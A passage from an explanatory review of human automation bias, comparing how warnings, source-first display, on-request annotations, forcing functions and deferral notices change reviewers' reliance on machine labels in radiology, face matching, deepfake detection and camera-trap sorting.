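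How closely people follow labels seems to depend more on the difficulty of the image than on the system's stated accuracy. In the same experiment, both correct and wrong labels had larger effects on difficult pairs than on easy ones. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that labels swayed people more when the faces wore masks. Relying more on labels for difficult images is reasonable when the labels are correct, but it doesn't protect reviewers from wrong ones.

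The effect of a message may also fade. Participants in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* trusted automation more after using a simulated face-recognition system than before. A reviewer who reads a notice on her first day may trust the software more after a month of mostly correct output.

### "Cancer present" or "cancer likely"

Designers can also hedge each annotation, as MacLeod and colleagues did with captions for blind people. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tried this with mammograms in *The message matters*. They showed students 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer, and placed a written message beside the image instead of a box on it. The simulated software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

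Four separate experiments, with 36 to 39 students in each, used different messages. Flagged images had the message "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. For each wording, one experiment left the unflagged images without a message and the other added an all-clear, "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Across the four versions, students missed more of the unflagged cancers than the flagged ones. Patterson and Kunar use the size of this gap to measure over-reliance. The gap was smaller with the wording "Cancer Likely", but students were also worse at telling cancers from healthy images. In the version with "Cancer Likely" and no all-clear, they even missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. A smaller gap is an improvement only if it comes from people catching more of the software's mistakes,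 rather than rejecting more of its correct warnings.

Hedging the message made no clear difference to false alarms. Whichever wording they saw, students called more healthy images cancerous when the software had flagged them. They missed the fewest cancers overall with "Cancer Present" on flagged images and no message on the others. The all-clear messages widened the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers and led to more misses overall. Patterson and Kunar had predicted this because they expected people to search an image more thoroughly if they hadn't been told it was clear.

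Even "Cancer Likely" greatly overstated the risk. Only 20 of the 110 flagged images contained a cancer, so a flag raised the chance of cancer from 10% to 18%. "Cancer Absent", however, was right on 95% of the images where it appeared. The researchers told students that the messages would sometimes be wrong, but not how often. A message that gave the true odds might have worked better than either wording. The comparison between wordings is also less reliable because they were tested in separate experiments, on groups that may have differed in skill.

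### "Please ignore the boxes"

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, used much blunter warnings. In each of three experiments, they trained 40 novices to search mammograms on which red boxes imitated computer-aided detection. Half the novices read about the benefits of the boxes and half about the drawbacks.

In the first experiment, Kunar and Watson gave participants a mild warning that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. In the other two, they warned participants that the boxes were often wrong and that people relied on them instead of searching properly. They then told these participants to ignore the boxes, while they asked the comparison group to use them. The table compares the errors of the warned group with those of the group that read about the benefits. The figures in brackets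 express the differences in standard deviations.

| | Mild warning, mass in half of the images | Strong warning, cancer in half of the images | Strong warning, cancer in a tenth of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, box on the target | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Misses, box elsewhere | No clear difference | Fewer (0.69) | No clear difference |
| Misses, no box | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
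| False alarms, box on a healthy image | No clear difference | Fewer (0.72) | Fewer (0.96) |

The strong warning reduced both false alarms and misses when half of the images contained a cancer, though the evidence for fewer misses was weak. When cancers were rarer, as they are in screening, it reduced only false alarms. Warned participants in that experiment also needed more evidence before they reported a cancer, which would tend to increase misses and may have offset any benefit from relying less on the boxes.

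Warned participants did not fully follow the instruction to ignore the boxes. Ignoring them would have lost participants the benefit of the correct ones, but they missed no more of the correctly marked cancers than people who had been encouraged to use the boxes. They also still made more errors when boxes were wrong. Kunar and Watson suggest that a bright red box attracts the eye whether people want it to or not, and that the warning makes them search further afterwards. Response times in the second experiment don't support a longer search, since warned participants averaged 1.6 seconds per image and the others 1.7. Warned participants may have spent less time on the boxes and more on the rest of the image, but Kunar and Watson did not track eye movements.

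No group received a neutral message, so the difference may come partly from the encouragement the other group received. This is a particular concern in the third experiment, where Kunar and Watson told the comparison group that the boxes accurately predicted where the cancer was, although only 60 of the 305 boxes contained a cancer. That badly misleading claim may have caused some of the false alarms that the warning seemed to prevent.

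According to Hua and colleagues, participants in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments also kept following labels on faces even when the researchers told them not to.

A warning about the bias itself did little to reduce it in a small study of text. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had six analysts assign topics to school improvement plans. Their choices agreed with an AI's 55% of the time when they worked alone and 73% when they saw its suggestions. When they also read a warning about anchoring and an instruction to be sceptical, agreement was still 71%. They worked faster with the warning than without it, which suggests that they did not check more carefully. However, the warned condition came last, so practice may have made them faster.

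### What a warning can cost

Of these messages, only the instruction to ignore the boxes clearly improved results when the machine was wrong. Saying whether a label came from a computer or a human, or giving an exact accuracy figure, did not clearly change how closely people followed the labels. The hedged wording changed people's decisions but did not improve them.

Kunar and Watson found no sign that their strong warning made people reject correct boxes, but with about 20 people in each group, they could have missed a modest increase in such rejections. Their participants were novices, and they suggest that such a warning might help trainee radiologists more than experienced ones. There is reason to expect that some warnings do make people reject correct annotations, because the students who read "Cancer Likely" missed flagged cancers.

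How much harm a warning can do depends on how often the machine is right. The most accurate face-recognition system that Carragher and Hancock tested gave 82 correct labels and two wrong ones, and participants already overruled at least 12 of the correct ones on average. A warning that made them reject three more correct labels would do more harm than good, even if it also led them to catch both wrong ones. For the weaker system, which gave 38 wrong labels out of 84, a warning strong enough to make people disregard the labels would reduce their accuracy very little.

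## Does it help to show the source before the annotation?

A warning beside a box or label still leaves the reviewer to form her opinion with the annotation in front of her. Source-first display avoids this in four steps:

1. She views the image, video or recording without annotations.
2. She records a judgement, preferably one specific enough to compare with the machine's, such as where a lump is and how likely it is to be cancer.
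3. The software saves her answer and reveals the annotation.
4. She keeps or revises her answer, and the software saves the second answer too.

According to Kunar, the US Food and Drug Administration requires readers to view a mammogram without computer-aided detection before they view it with the aid. But a reader can easily look at the image without settling on an answer before seeing the annotation.

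If a reviewer records an answer before seeing the annotation, the annotation can't have influenced that answer, which removes one cause of double counting. Comparing her first and final answers also shows how often the annotation corrected her and how often it misled her. Whether her final decisions improve depends on how she then revises her first answer, which she may be reluctant to change.

Suppose the radiologist from the first example records odds of 3:1 for "normal", and the software then shows an "abnormal" label with a likelihood ratio of 9:1. Her odds should become 3:1 for "abnormal". If she gives the label half its proper weight (an exponent of ½, so that 9 counts as 3), she ends up at even odds and will probably keep her first answer. She would resist a wrong label in the same way, so showing the source first may protect her from bad advice but also lead her to reject some good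 advice.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside each X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then change their answers.

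The system gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle, or flag, beside those that scored 60% or more. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the majority opinion of 10 to 13 experts who had annotated the same X-rays. When choosing the X-rays, the researchers favoured those on which the experts disagreed.

| | Concurrent | Source-first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
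| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Answers that matched the experts' | 91% | 90% |

The last row is less informative than it looks. Only 7% of the findings were present and every answer was preset to "no", so a radiologist who changed nothing would have scored 93%. The first row is more useful, but with so few participants, the difference between 71% and 65% is only weak evidence.

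A separate analysis gives a clearer picture of what the flags did. Radiologists would report more flagged than unflagged findings even if they never saw a flag, because the system tends to flag things that are visible. Fogliato and colleagues therefore looked at what happened on either side of the 60% threshold. A finding that scores 61% should be about as easy to see as one that scores 59%, but only the first has a red triangle. For each display they fitted a line with a break in it:

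share reported = a + b × AI's score + jump (flagged findings only)

The jump in reporting at the threshold was 0.24 with concurrent display and 0.11 with source-first display. The raw figures show the same pattern. Concurrent readers reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while source-first readers reported 25% and 40%.

Source-first readers also showed a jump, which is odd because they made nearly all their decisions before they saw a flag. After seeing the flags, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. In 47 of those cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, which raised the share of flagged findings they reported from roughly 61% to 65%. Unless those changes were concentrated just above the threshold, most of the jump must have existed before they saw the flags. Perhaps the findings just above 60% were more obvious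 than those just below. That would have inflated the jump for concurrent readers too, so the difference between the two jumps (0.13) is probably a better estimate of the extra influence of concurrent flags than the concurrent readers' full jump of 0.24.

Most of this extra influence was on findings that were not urgent. Concurrent readers reported 76% of the flagged findings that were not urgent, and source-first readers reported 65%. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues decided on this comparison only after seeing the main results. They suggest that radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings.

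They also separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, using only the findings they expected experts to disagree on least, because the majority opinion is most trustworthy for those findings.

| | Concurrent | Source-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: correct answers | 96% | 94% |
| AI right: false alarms | 4% | 6% |
| AI right: misses | 11% | 8% |
| AI wrong: correct answers | 62% | 66% |
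| AI wrong: false alarms | 41% | 36% |
| AI wrong: misses | 27% | 25% |

Source-first readers did better than concurrent readers when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, as one would expect if they paid less attention to it. When the AI was right, their lower accuracy came entirely from false alarms, which they seldom withdrew after seeing that the AI had flagged nothing. They missed fewer findings in these cases than the concurrent readers did. All these differences are small enough to be chance, particularly the four-point difference when the AI was wrong.

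If the rates were accurate, though, source-first display would lose two correct answers in every 100 findings where the AI was right and gain four in every 100 where it was wrong. The losses and gains would be equal if the AI were wrong about a third of the findings. This system was wrong about roughly 6% of them, so concurrent display would have produced more correct answers.

### Time and second opinions

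Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to slow them down. Those who read the X-ray first often spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it. Individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so an experiment with 19 people could easily have missed a moderate difference in speed between the groups.

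Source-first readers found the software less helpful. They called its advice useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% among concurrent readers. They also gave it a lower average rating for making them faster, 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. If a hospital introduced source-first display, its staff might therefore stop using the software, even if their reading took no longer.

The display also affected how radiologists responded when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, concurrent readers wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time and source-first readers 9% of the time. These rates varied a lot between individuals, and some never asked for a second opinion. If the difference is real, concurrent readers were treating the AI's disagreement as a reason to check further, which accuracy scores do not capture.

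### Boxes that appear after the first answer

Kunar tested whether it helps novices to see a mammogram before its annotations, using the set-up described earlier in which one image in ten contained a cancer and many of the boxes were wrong. In each of her two experiments, 20 students read 1,000 images with boxes shown at the same time as the image and 1,000 with boxes that appeared only after they had answered. Students did the two conditions in separate sessions, and the order of the sessions varied between students.

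In the first experiment, after answering, students could ask to see the image again with any box the software had placed on it. In the second, they always saw it again and had to answer a second time.

| | Concurrent | After the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Optional boxes: cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| Optional boxes: false alarms | 30% | 17% |
| Compulsory boxes: cancers missed | 29% | 21% |
| Compulsory boxes: false alarms | No clear difference | No clear difference |

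When the boxes were optional, students asked for them on 34% of images. They asked about as often when there was no cancer as when there was one, so they were not choosing the images where a box would help most. They missed more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, presumably because they often had not looked at the box.

False alarms seem to have dropped for the same reason, which is that students seldom saw the optional boxes. When they asked to see a false box on a healthy image, they made more false alarms than they did with concurrent boxes. This suggests that recording an answer first gave little protection once they saw the box. It doesn't prove that the box misled them, because they may have asked mainly when they were already suspicious.

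When the boxes were compulsory, students missed fewer cancers with source-first display than with concurrent display, with no clear increase in false alarms. The reduction came from images where the box was in the wrong place. But when the box was on the cancer, students missed 11% of cancers with source-first display and 6% with concurrent display. When a cancer had no box, there was no clear difference between the two.

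Surprisingly, students missed correctly marked cancers more often when the boxes appeared a moment after the image than when they appeared with it. Kunar suggests that a box is harder to ignore when it appears with the image, and that people who have already answered tend to dismiss evidence against their answer. The students also spent an average of only half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first.

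Because the second look was so short, Kunar doubts that students found more cancers by searching again. She thinks a misplaced box may have convinced them that the software had noticed something they had missed. Students answered only "cancer" or "no cancer", so one who mistook the harmless patch in the box for a cancer would have been marked correct if the image had a cancer elsewhere. However, if boxes were more persuasive when they came second, false boxes on healthy images should have caused more false alarms with source-first display than with concurrent display. False boxes led to more false alarms than no box, but there was no clear difference between the two displays. It seems at least as likely that students found these cancers in the first search, before a box could draw their attention away, and kept their answers.

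Kunar recommends the compulsory version as the default in clinics. Her boxes correctly marked only 60 of the 100 cancers, however, and the recommendation depends on that. Suppose better software marked 90 of them and students' error rates stayed the same. The five-point loss on marked cancers would then cost four or five cancers, while the gain on the other ten would save no more than three. Concurrent display would find more cancers, just as it would probably have served the veterinary radiologists better with their fairly accurate system. (Students' error rates might of course change with better software, since they would have more reason to trust the boxes.)

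The two versions are also hard to compare. Many responses in the first experiment were implausibly fast, and Kunar removed 14% of the data because responses were too fast or too slow. She then encouraged students in the second experiment to take their time. That advice may explain some of the difference between 32% and 21% of cancers missed.

### Deepfakes and faces

Video reviewers face a similar choice when software estimates whether a clip is fake. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues recruited 15,016 people for two online studies of how well people and a leading detection model recognise deepfakes (videos manipulated by software).

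*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes one study in which participants watched a single video and set a slider anywhere from completely confident it was fake to completely confident it was real. They then saw a model's estimate and could move the slider again. The model had won a public competition and classified 78% of the videos correctly.

Groh and colleagues report that people with access to the model's prediction were more accurate than people alone or the model alone, even though participants moved the slider only 24% of the time and moved it to the other side only 12% of the time.

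Wrong predictions also often lowered participants' accuracy, even though participants had already recorded an answer before seeing the prediction. Seeing the source first therefore did not fully protect participants, just as it had not protected the people matching faces in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. But no participant saw the prediction together with the video from the start, so we can't tell from these results whether showing both at once would have done more harm.

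Two experiments that compared when the advice appears found little difference overall. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (Cooper, Lim and colleagues, 2025), participants looked for deepfakes with the AI's advice either on the screen from the start or shown after they had made a first evaluation. The timing had no significant effect.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports several experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. When the AI's advice was delayed or shown only in some cases, people followed wrong advice less often but also ignored correct advice more often. Their overall performance did not differ significantly from when the advice appeared with the photographs. People were less likely to follow advice that contradicted their first answer, and they felt more confident when they rejected wrong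 advice than when they accepted correct advice.

These averages fit the trade-off in the X-rays and mammograms, since losses on correct advice can cancel out gains on wrong advice.

### When the machine's verdict arrives second

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, looked more closely at what happens to a good first judgement when people then see a wrong AI verdict. Their participants read witness statements, so the experiments are evidence about the order of judgement and advice, but not about how people see images.

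In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. The seven statements in each case either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

One group saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or modified it, then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. Both groups could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

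| | AI's rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgement correct | 37% | 66% |
| AI right: own judgement correct in both cases | 63% | 35% |
| AI wrong: correct when confirming or modifying its rating | 34% | 43% |

The first row compares people who had seen a wrong rating with people who had not, so it is weaker support for source-first display than it appears. The last row is a fairer test because both groups could see the rating, and the difference there is small enough to be chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards.

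Only 10 of these 74 people accepted the AI's verdict, so another 32 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. Many seem to have compromised between the statements and the AI's verdict. A study that counted only agreement with the AI would have found little automation bias here, even though fewer than half of the participants chose the right answer.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with guilt rated from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average guilt rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's rating. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. There was no clear difference when the AI was right, perhaps because the statements were so clear that a correct rating added little.

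With the AI's rating on the screen, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the other group. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the wrong ratings again undid the benefit of judging first. The second experiment is less convincing on this point, because participants used the 100-point scale for their own judgements and the three-point scale to modify the AI's, so their accuracy before and after seeing its rating can't be compared directly.

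Earlier experiments on the order of judgement and advice have also had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Fogliato and colleagues call that gain marginal, and Fogliato had found no effect of order in a similar earlier experiment.

### How firmly people hold their first answer

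Reviewers who judge the source before seeing the annotation can anchor on their own judgment. In theory, this could make source-first display worse than concurrent display whenever the machine is more accurate than the reviewer.

The veterinary radiologists come close to showing this. They changed only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI, and they would have gained from changing more, at least by the standard of the experts' majority opinion. The AI matched that opinion on 94% of findings, the source-first readers matched it on 90%, and the two disagreed on about 11%. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one of the two must be right in any disagreement. The AI must therefore have been right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. Agarwal and colleagues found the same automation neglect in radiologists reading chest X-rays.

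Agudo and colleagues' participants, by contrast, often abandoned a correct first answer. Experts may hold their opinions more firmly than lay people, but the interfaces also differed. The radiologists' own answers stayed in place unless they changed them, whereas Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so the machine's answer became the default even though they had judged first. People may stay close to whichever answer they are given to edit. Neither experiment varied which answer that was, but a study could easily do so by giving half the reviewers their own answer to edit and half the machine's.

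Reviewers may also search less carefully in the first step if they know that help is coming. Du-Crow and colleagues found that people searched less of an image before the marks appeared than when they expected no marks, which they called a safety-net effect. Kunar argues that her second experiment is evidence against this, because source-first readers found more cancers. But she compared them with people who had boxes from the start, while Du-Crow and colleagues compared theirs with people who had no boxes. The results could both be right if people search best when they expect no help, less well when help comes later, and worst when a misplaced box is there from the start.

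A less thorough first search would weaken the main argument for source-first display, because the first answer would no longer show what the reader can do alone. It would also distort the measure of how much the software helps. If a reader misses a tumour at first and then finds it with the software's help, the software will get credit in the saved answers, even though she might have found the tumour herself had she expected no help. A hospital could check for this by including some images without annotations and telling readers in advance that none will follow for those images.

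### Rules for changing an answer

Forensic scientists address a similar problem with a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one may start to see features in the smudge that match the suspect's print. The procedure therefore requires her to examine the crime-scene print and record its features before she sees the suspect's. She can still revise her description afterward, but she has to record what she changed and why, so that others can see which features she noticed only after seeing the suspect's print.

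The same record could be useful with machine annotations, but reviewers would need to justify keeping an answer that conflicts with the machine's, as well as changing one. An examiner who has to justify every change will make fewer, which suits a procedure meant to keep the suspect's print from influencing her description. The veterinary radiologists already made too few changes, so reviewers like them might do better with the added requirement. Fogliato and colleagues suggest something similar for concurrent display, where radiologists would explain why they disagreed with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding, or get a second radiologist's opinion. They warn that such demands can make people less willing to use the software.

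Another option is to have someone else make the final decision. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. The third party has no earlier answer to defend, but she could still anchor on one of the two opinions unless she examines the source before reading them.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used a similar division of labour at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators read short sentences in 11 languages and labelled what each revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a parent or a vegetarian. They did this before anyone considered a language model's labels. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements between the model and the annotators, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

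This keeps the model's labels out of the first judgement, but models still influenced the annotators' work. A language model had helped identify the patterns that experts used to write the annotators' guidelines, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which a model disagreed with older labels. Reviewing disagreements also can't catch mistakes that the annotator and the model share, although the expert's random checks might find some. Gao and colleagues adopted this order to reduce anchoring and did not compare it with showing the model's labels from the start.

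Software can also combine the two judgements without showing the reviewer the machine's answer. *Beyond AI advice* argues for this approach, which it calls independent aggregation, and uses the deepfake data as one of its examples. If a moderator thinks a clip is 60% likely to be fake (odds of 1.5:1) and the model's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4:1, the combined odds are 6:1, or about 86%. The formula would have to account for evidence the two judgements share, but using it would avoid anchoring on either answer. But the moderator would never get the chance to look again at something the model had noticed and she had missed.

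## Does it help to hide annotations until they are asked for, or to withhold some of them?

Source-first display always shows the annotation eventually, while on-request display shows it only if the reviewer asks. Designers can also make every reviewer wait before the annotation appears. Selective withholding shows some annotations and hides others, usually the ones most likely to be wrong. The software can also hide part of an annotation, such as the score beside a possible match. Any of these methods may protect reviewers from wrong annotations, but they can also deprive reviewers of correct ones.

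### Asking about one place at a time

Interactive CAD hides its findings until the reader clicks on a place in a mammogram that worries her. It then displays its finding there, if it has one, with a score for how suspicious it is. The reader has to find the lesion herself, and the software only helps her judge it. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) described a workstation that worked like this.

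*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared ordinary computer-aided detection (CAD) marks with interactive CAD, which shows marks only on request. Nine screening radiologists and three residents twice read 200 examinations, 80 of which showed cancer. In one session they recorded their findings, switched on the ordinary marks and recorded their findings again. In the other they used interactive CAD. The study scored how well readers located cancers while keeping false alarms as low as they usually are in screening, with 1 as a perfect score. Readers scored 0.57 without help and 0.62 with interactive CAD, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ordinary marks did not change their score. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, readers found 73 of the 80 cancers with interactive CAD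 and 67 with ordinary marks.

Hupse and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. Most readers clicked on only a few places, so they saw fewer false marks. Readers also paid more attention to a place when its score contradicted their opinion.

But interactive CAD also gave a score for each finding, whereas the ordinary marks were only outlines, so the scores may have caused the improvement. The ordinary marks also appeared after readers had recorded their findings, and people who have already answered can be slow to change their minds. Kunar adds that cancers were far more common than in real screening and that readers saw some of the mammograms twice.

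Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tracked people's eyes during an artificial search task modelled on breast screening. In one experiment, marks appeared automatically, and people missed more of the unmarked targets than they did without any marks, especially when targets were rare. In another, people clicked on a place to get the software's recommendation, and there was no such increase in misses. This suggests that interactive CAD does less harm to the search of unmarked areas. However, as Kunar points out, Drew and colleagues compared each version only with no CAD, not with the other version.

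### When nobody asks

A reader can't click on a lesion she hasn't noticed. Imagine that a radiologist working alone would miss 30 cancers out of 100, never looking at 10 of them and wrongly dismissing the other 20, and that the software detects 90% of each. Automatic marks would give her a chance to correct 27 of her misses. Interactive CAD could help with at most 18, and if she clicked on only half of the places she was about to dismiss, it could help with nine. (These numbers are invented, but radiologists do miss many cancers in both ways.)

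Software that shows all its marks at once when the reader asks would avoid part of this problem, since she could see marks on places she had overlooked. But Kunar's students asked for the marks on only 34% of images. A reader who feels sure that an image is normal has little reason to ask, even if she is sure only because she has missed something.

Radiologists may ignore marks even when the software shows all of them. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found that software reduced radiologists' errors on mammograms, but that the radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of its marks. Hiding marks might therefore do less harm than expected at some hospitals, where radiologists already ignore many of them.

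### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and pauses to interrupt quick, habitual decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI systems have adopted such *cognitive forcing functions*, which are meant to make users think before accepting a machine's advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants. Each participant saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions. For about a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the right ingredient in the photograph and suggested replacing a different one.

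Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. For others, it appeared only if they clicked a button, only after they had given their own answer, or after a 30-second wait presented as the AI processing the image. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing designs as one group, then compared them individually and found no clear differences between them. The table shows how often people identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

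| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Participants followed 64% of the wrong suggestions when they saw them immediately and 48% with the forcing designs. Even with forcing, they did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the suggestions were wrong.

The forcing designs left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so they probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right. By calculation from the table, people identified the ingredient in about 72% of the meals the AI got right when they saw its suggestion at once, and in about 67% with forcing. If the gain when the AI was wrong and the loss when it was right stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI erred on fewer than about one meal in five. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, but it suggests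 the same trade-off as source-first display.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but in the whole group these differences could be due to chance. People did best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a conflict between what works and what users will accept. People may also trust a system less because they notice more of its mistakes, which is reasonable if it is wrong a quarter of the time.

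The researchers then split participants by *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who identified the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed effort more, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The share who also chose the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the first group, but only from 3% to 6% in the second, which could be chance. These results only weakly support Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard, because the two groups gained almost equally in identifying the right ingredient. The groups differed more clearly in their opinions of the designs. People who enjoyed effort trusted and liked the forcing designs less than seeing the suggestion at once, while the others showed no clear preference.

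Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty. A system that can identify those cases could also withhold its answer altogether.

### When the model defers

Conservationists use *camera traps*, which take a picture when something moves nearby. About seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal, because heat or wind can also trigger the camera. Software can sort most of the pictures and pass the doubtful ones to people, which researchers call *deferring*.

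Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built such a system for pictures from the Serengeti. A model gave each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal, and the system deferred when the score fell between two thresholds:

defer if θ₁ ≤ score ≤ θ₂

They chose the thresholds that gave the highest combined accuracy on past data while limiting how many pictures went to people, and settled on sending people 1% of them. On those data, the model alone was 97.2% accurate and individual volunteers were 96.1%. With a perfect choice between the model and the volunteer for each picture, accuracy would have reached 99.4%.

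Such calculations assume that people judge a picture the same way whether or not they know a model has deferred. To test this, Bondi and colleagues asked 198 online participants to judge 80 deferred pictures. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model's guess was right for half of them.

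| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% |
| Model's guess | about 56.5% |
| Notice and guess | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the published averages.) People did best when they knew the model had deferred but didn't see its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made participants expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long participants looked.

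Showing the guess without the notice lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on the pictures the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. Even without the guess, people tended to do worse on the pictures the model got wrong. Most of them already agreed with the model when it was right, so its guess could correct fewer answers. When it was wrong, their accuracy was close to chance and they were easier to sway. Their accuracy stayed close to chance when the notice accompanied a wrong guess, so the notice may have warned them not to rely on the guess.

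These results don't show that software should always withhold uncertain guesses. If people had reacted the same way to a model that was right on more than about 63% of the deferred pictures, its guesses would have helped on balance. Participants also had reason to trust the model, since it had been right on nine of ten practice pictures.

The benefit of the notice may not last in real use either. In the experiment, only half of the pictures carried it, so those pictures stood out. A volunteer who receives only deferred pictures would see the same notice every time and might stop noticing it. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other datasets, tasks or levels of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti pictures also did better with the notice, but their other results differed somewhat from those of the online participants.

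### What a missing annotation can mean

Reviewers can learn something from a missing annotation if they know why it is missing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans are abnormal. One program marks 90 of the abnormal scans and 90 of the normal ones. Only 10 of the 820 unmarked scans are abnormal, so an unmarked scan has about a 1% chance of being abnormal, compared with 10% for the whole set. A second program labels every scan "normal" or "abnormal" except the 100 it finds hardest. If 30 of those are abnormal, an unlabeled scan has a 30% chance of being abnormal. The reviewer sees a scan without annotations in both cases, but should be much more suspicious of it in the second.

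A reviewer who takes a blank to mean "nothing found" when the system was too uncertain to say might relax when she should be most careful. Even blanks that do mean "nothing found" can mislead people. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, describe an experiment by Alberdi and others on mammograms with cancers that computer-aided detection (CAD) had missed. Readers without CAD recognised cancer in 46% of cases, and those with CAD in 21%. An interface could use different messages for "nothing found", "too uncertain to say" and "hidden until you ask". The message "too uncertain to say" would still influence the reviewer, but it would encourage her to look more closely.

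The choice of which cases to send to a person can also reveal what the software found. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a breast-screening workflow that Ng and others simulated with more than 280,000 past examinations. The software replaces the second human reader when it agrees with the first, and a second person reads the mammogram only when the software and the first reader disagree. In the simulation, this removed up to 87% of second readings while maintaining screening performance. But a second reader who knows the rule would know that either the first reader or the software had found something suspicious, even if the screen hid both results. A simulation based on past readings can't show how that knowledge would affect the second reader.

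The same review describes software that compares a radiologist's finished report with its own findings and alerts her only if they differ, so it can't influence her first reading. For a yes-or-no question, though, an alert reveals the software's answer, because it must be the opposite of hers. If no alert appears, she may take that as confirmation, although she and the software may have made the same mistake.

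### Hiding scores and ranks

Fingerprint examiners often start from a list of database prints that police software has ranked by similarity to a print from a crime scene. The ranking is itself a machine annotation, since it implies that the first candidate is the most likely match. An examiner who expects the match at the top may accept the first print on weaker evidence and examine the lower ones less carefully.

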